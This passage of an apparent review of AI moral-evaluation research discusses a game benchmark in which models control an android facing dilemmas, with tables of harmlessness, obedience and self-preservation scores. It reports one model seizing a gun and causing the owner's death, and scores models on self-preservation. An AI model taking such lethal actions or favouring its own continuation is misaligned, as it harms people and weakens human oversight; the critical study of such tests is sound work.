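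They tested 12 models: Gemma 3 27B, Mistral Small 3.1 and 3.2, GLM-4.5V, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, o3-mini, o3, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 with and without its "thinking" mode. OpenAI and Anthropic have released many newer models since, including the GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 that Zhu and Lazar used, and even those now have successors. Here are the scores for six of the 12, on a scale from 0 to 1:

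| Model | Harmlessness | Obedience | Self-preservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5V | 0.684 | 0.351 | 0.543 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.371 | 0.469 | 0.619 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.538 | 0.545 | 0.499 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.608 | 0.284 | 0.530 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.631 | 0.459 | 0.482 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, thinking | 0.586 | 0.293 | 0.535 |

Much of the difference comes from a scene of domestic violence in which the android must disobey her owner to protect the child. GLM-4.5V always protected the child, while GPT-4o mini did so in 9.7% of its responses. GPT-4.1 also always protected the child, but then took the owner's gun and ended up causing his death. GPT-4.1 mini obeyed the owner and stayed where it was.

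Li and colleagues treat higher scores as better on every dimension, so GPT-4.1 mini gets credit for standing still, though few people would want a household robot to behave that way. The problem is clearer in their combined score for how far a model defers to humans, which counts self-preservation against the model. A model with perfect marks on all three dimensions would therefore get only 0.5 out of 1.

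The ratings are even more doubtful in a scene where the android can shoot another android to get information about dangerous ones. The researchers rated shooting as harmless and obedient, because the information helps to protect humans, and refusing as harmful and disobedient. Ten of the 12 models never fired. Someone who thinks the androids can suffer would say these models chose well. The three raters agreed closely before they discussed their differences, but they were all working on the same project.

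The best part of the study does not depend on these ratings. Li and colleagues also described the shooting dilemma in a short text and compared the models' choices with those in the game. GPT-4.1 mini shot the android every time in the text version and never in the game. Nine of the 12 models changed significantly, and the other three had chosen to shoot in less than 4% of their text responses, so they had little room to change. For seven models, the researchers then added dialogue and images to the text step by step. The percentages of responses that chose to shoot include:

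| Version of the dilemma | GPT-4o | o3 | Mistral Small 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short text | 22.9% | 87.3% | 28.8% |
| Text with dialogue | 0.1% | 64.2% | 19.9% |
| Text with images | 0.2% | 40.2% | 27.4% |
| Text with both | 0.0% | 17.5% | 53.1% |
| Game | 0.0% | 0.0% | 16.9% |

Li and colleagues emphasise the images, but dialogue alone changed GPT-4o's answer. For Mistral Small 3.1, dialogue and images each lowered the percentage slightly, but together they nearly doubled it. A tester with only the short text would have predicted the models' choices in the game poorly, even though both versions posed the same dilemma.

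The game is much richer than a grid with rubbish on it, but it is still a toy domain. Its writers invented the conflicts for dramatic effect, and the model chooses from a menu that appears whenever a decision is due. A robot on a hospital ward would have to notice problems itself, and it could call a nurse even if nobody had offered that option. The models' training data may also have included descriptions of the game. Li and colleagues found no consistent change in results on the text dilemma when they replaced the characters' names, which is reassuring, though a model might still recognise the plot.

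### Old and new tests compared

| | Older systems | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Number of cases | Often between one and four | From eight to over 97,000 |
| Shared benchmarks | Very few | Several for values and judgements, but no common version of the norms |
| Source of the answers | Often the designers, otherwise lay people, experts or rules | Often crowd workers, otherwise experts, the researchers or another model |
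| Realism | Toy domains, usually with input prepared by hand | Ordinary language, but mostly invented cases that highlight what matters |
| Link to behaviour in use | Almost none | Seldom examined |

The gain in numbers is easy to exaggerate. *ABHBench* collected thousands of responses from each model, but these were repeated answers to at most 30 rated decisions. Models can also take different paths through the story and so face different decisions, which makes their scores harder to compare than scores on a fixed list of questions.

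The sharing of test materials has improved more clearly. Zhu and Lazar reused another team's cases, rescored the original responses and found a fault in the answer key. Reviewers of the older systems recorded hardly any such reuse between separate teams.

However, authors still sometimes judge the outputs themselves. Flynn presents his test as an answer to the complaint about prepackaged cases. He gave 13 systems scenes from his own science-fiction novels, followed by questions such as whether a robot child's pain differs from a human child's. The model can still tell from the questions which moral issue to consider. Flynn designed the scoring scale and was one of the two human raters. Claude did the main blind scoring, although it was also one of the systems tested. The two human raters agreed perfectly in rank order, but Flynn acknowledges that this is only pilot evidence.

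On realism, only five of the 69 papers that Snoswell and colleagues reviewed used anything other than text. Only two used interactive scenarios, so in nearly all the others the model's answer had no effect on what happened next.

Evidence about how models behave in use has come mostly from outside these benchmarks. IBM's *The AI ethics illusion* describes a study in which Anthropic analysed more than 300,000 conversations with its own model, Claude, and identified 3,307 values in the replies. Claude usually supported the values users expressed, and strongly resisted the user in about 3% of conversations, typically when a request broke the company's rules. The study's advantage over tests with invented dilemmas is that it examined requests from real users. But listing values doesn't show whether Claude was right to agree with a user, and Anthropic has an interest in how its product appears.

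Researchers could connect the two kinds of evidence by checking whether the models with the best benchmark scores also behave best in recorded use. Snoswell and colleagues give a reason not to assume this, since they hold that a model's understanding of moral concepts does not predict whether it will act on them. A hospital that chose a model for its score on *ETHICS* would be assuming that a high score means better behavior in use, which the score alone cannot establish.
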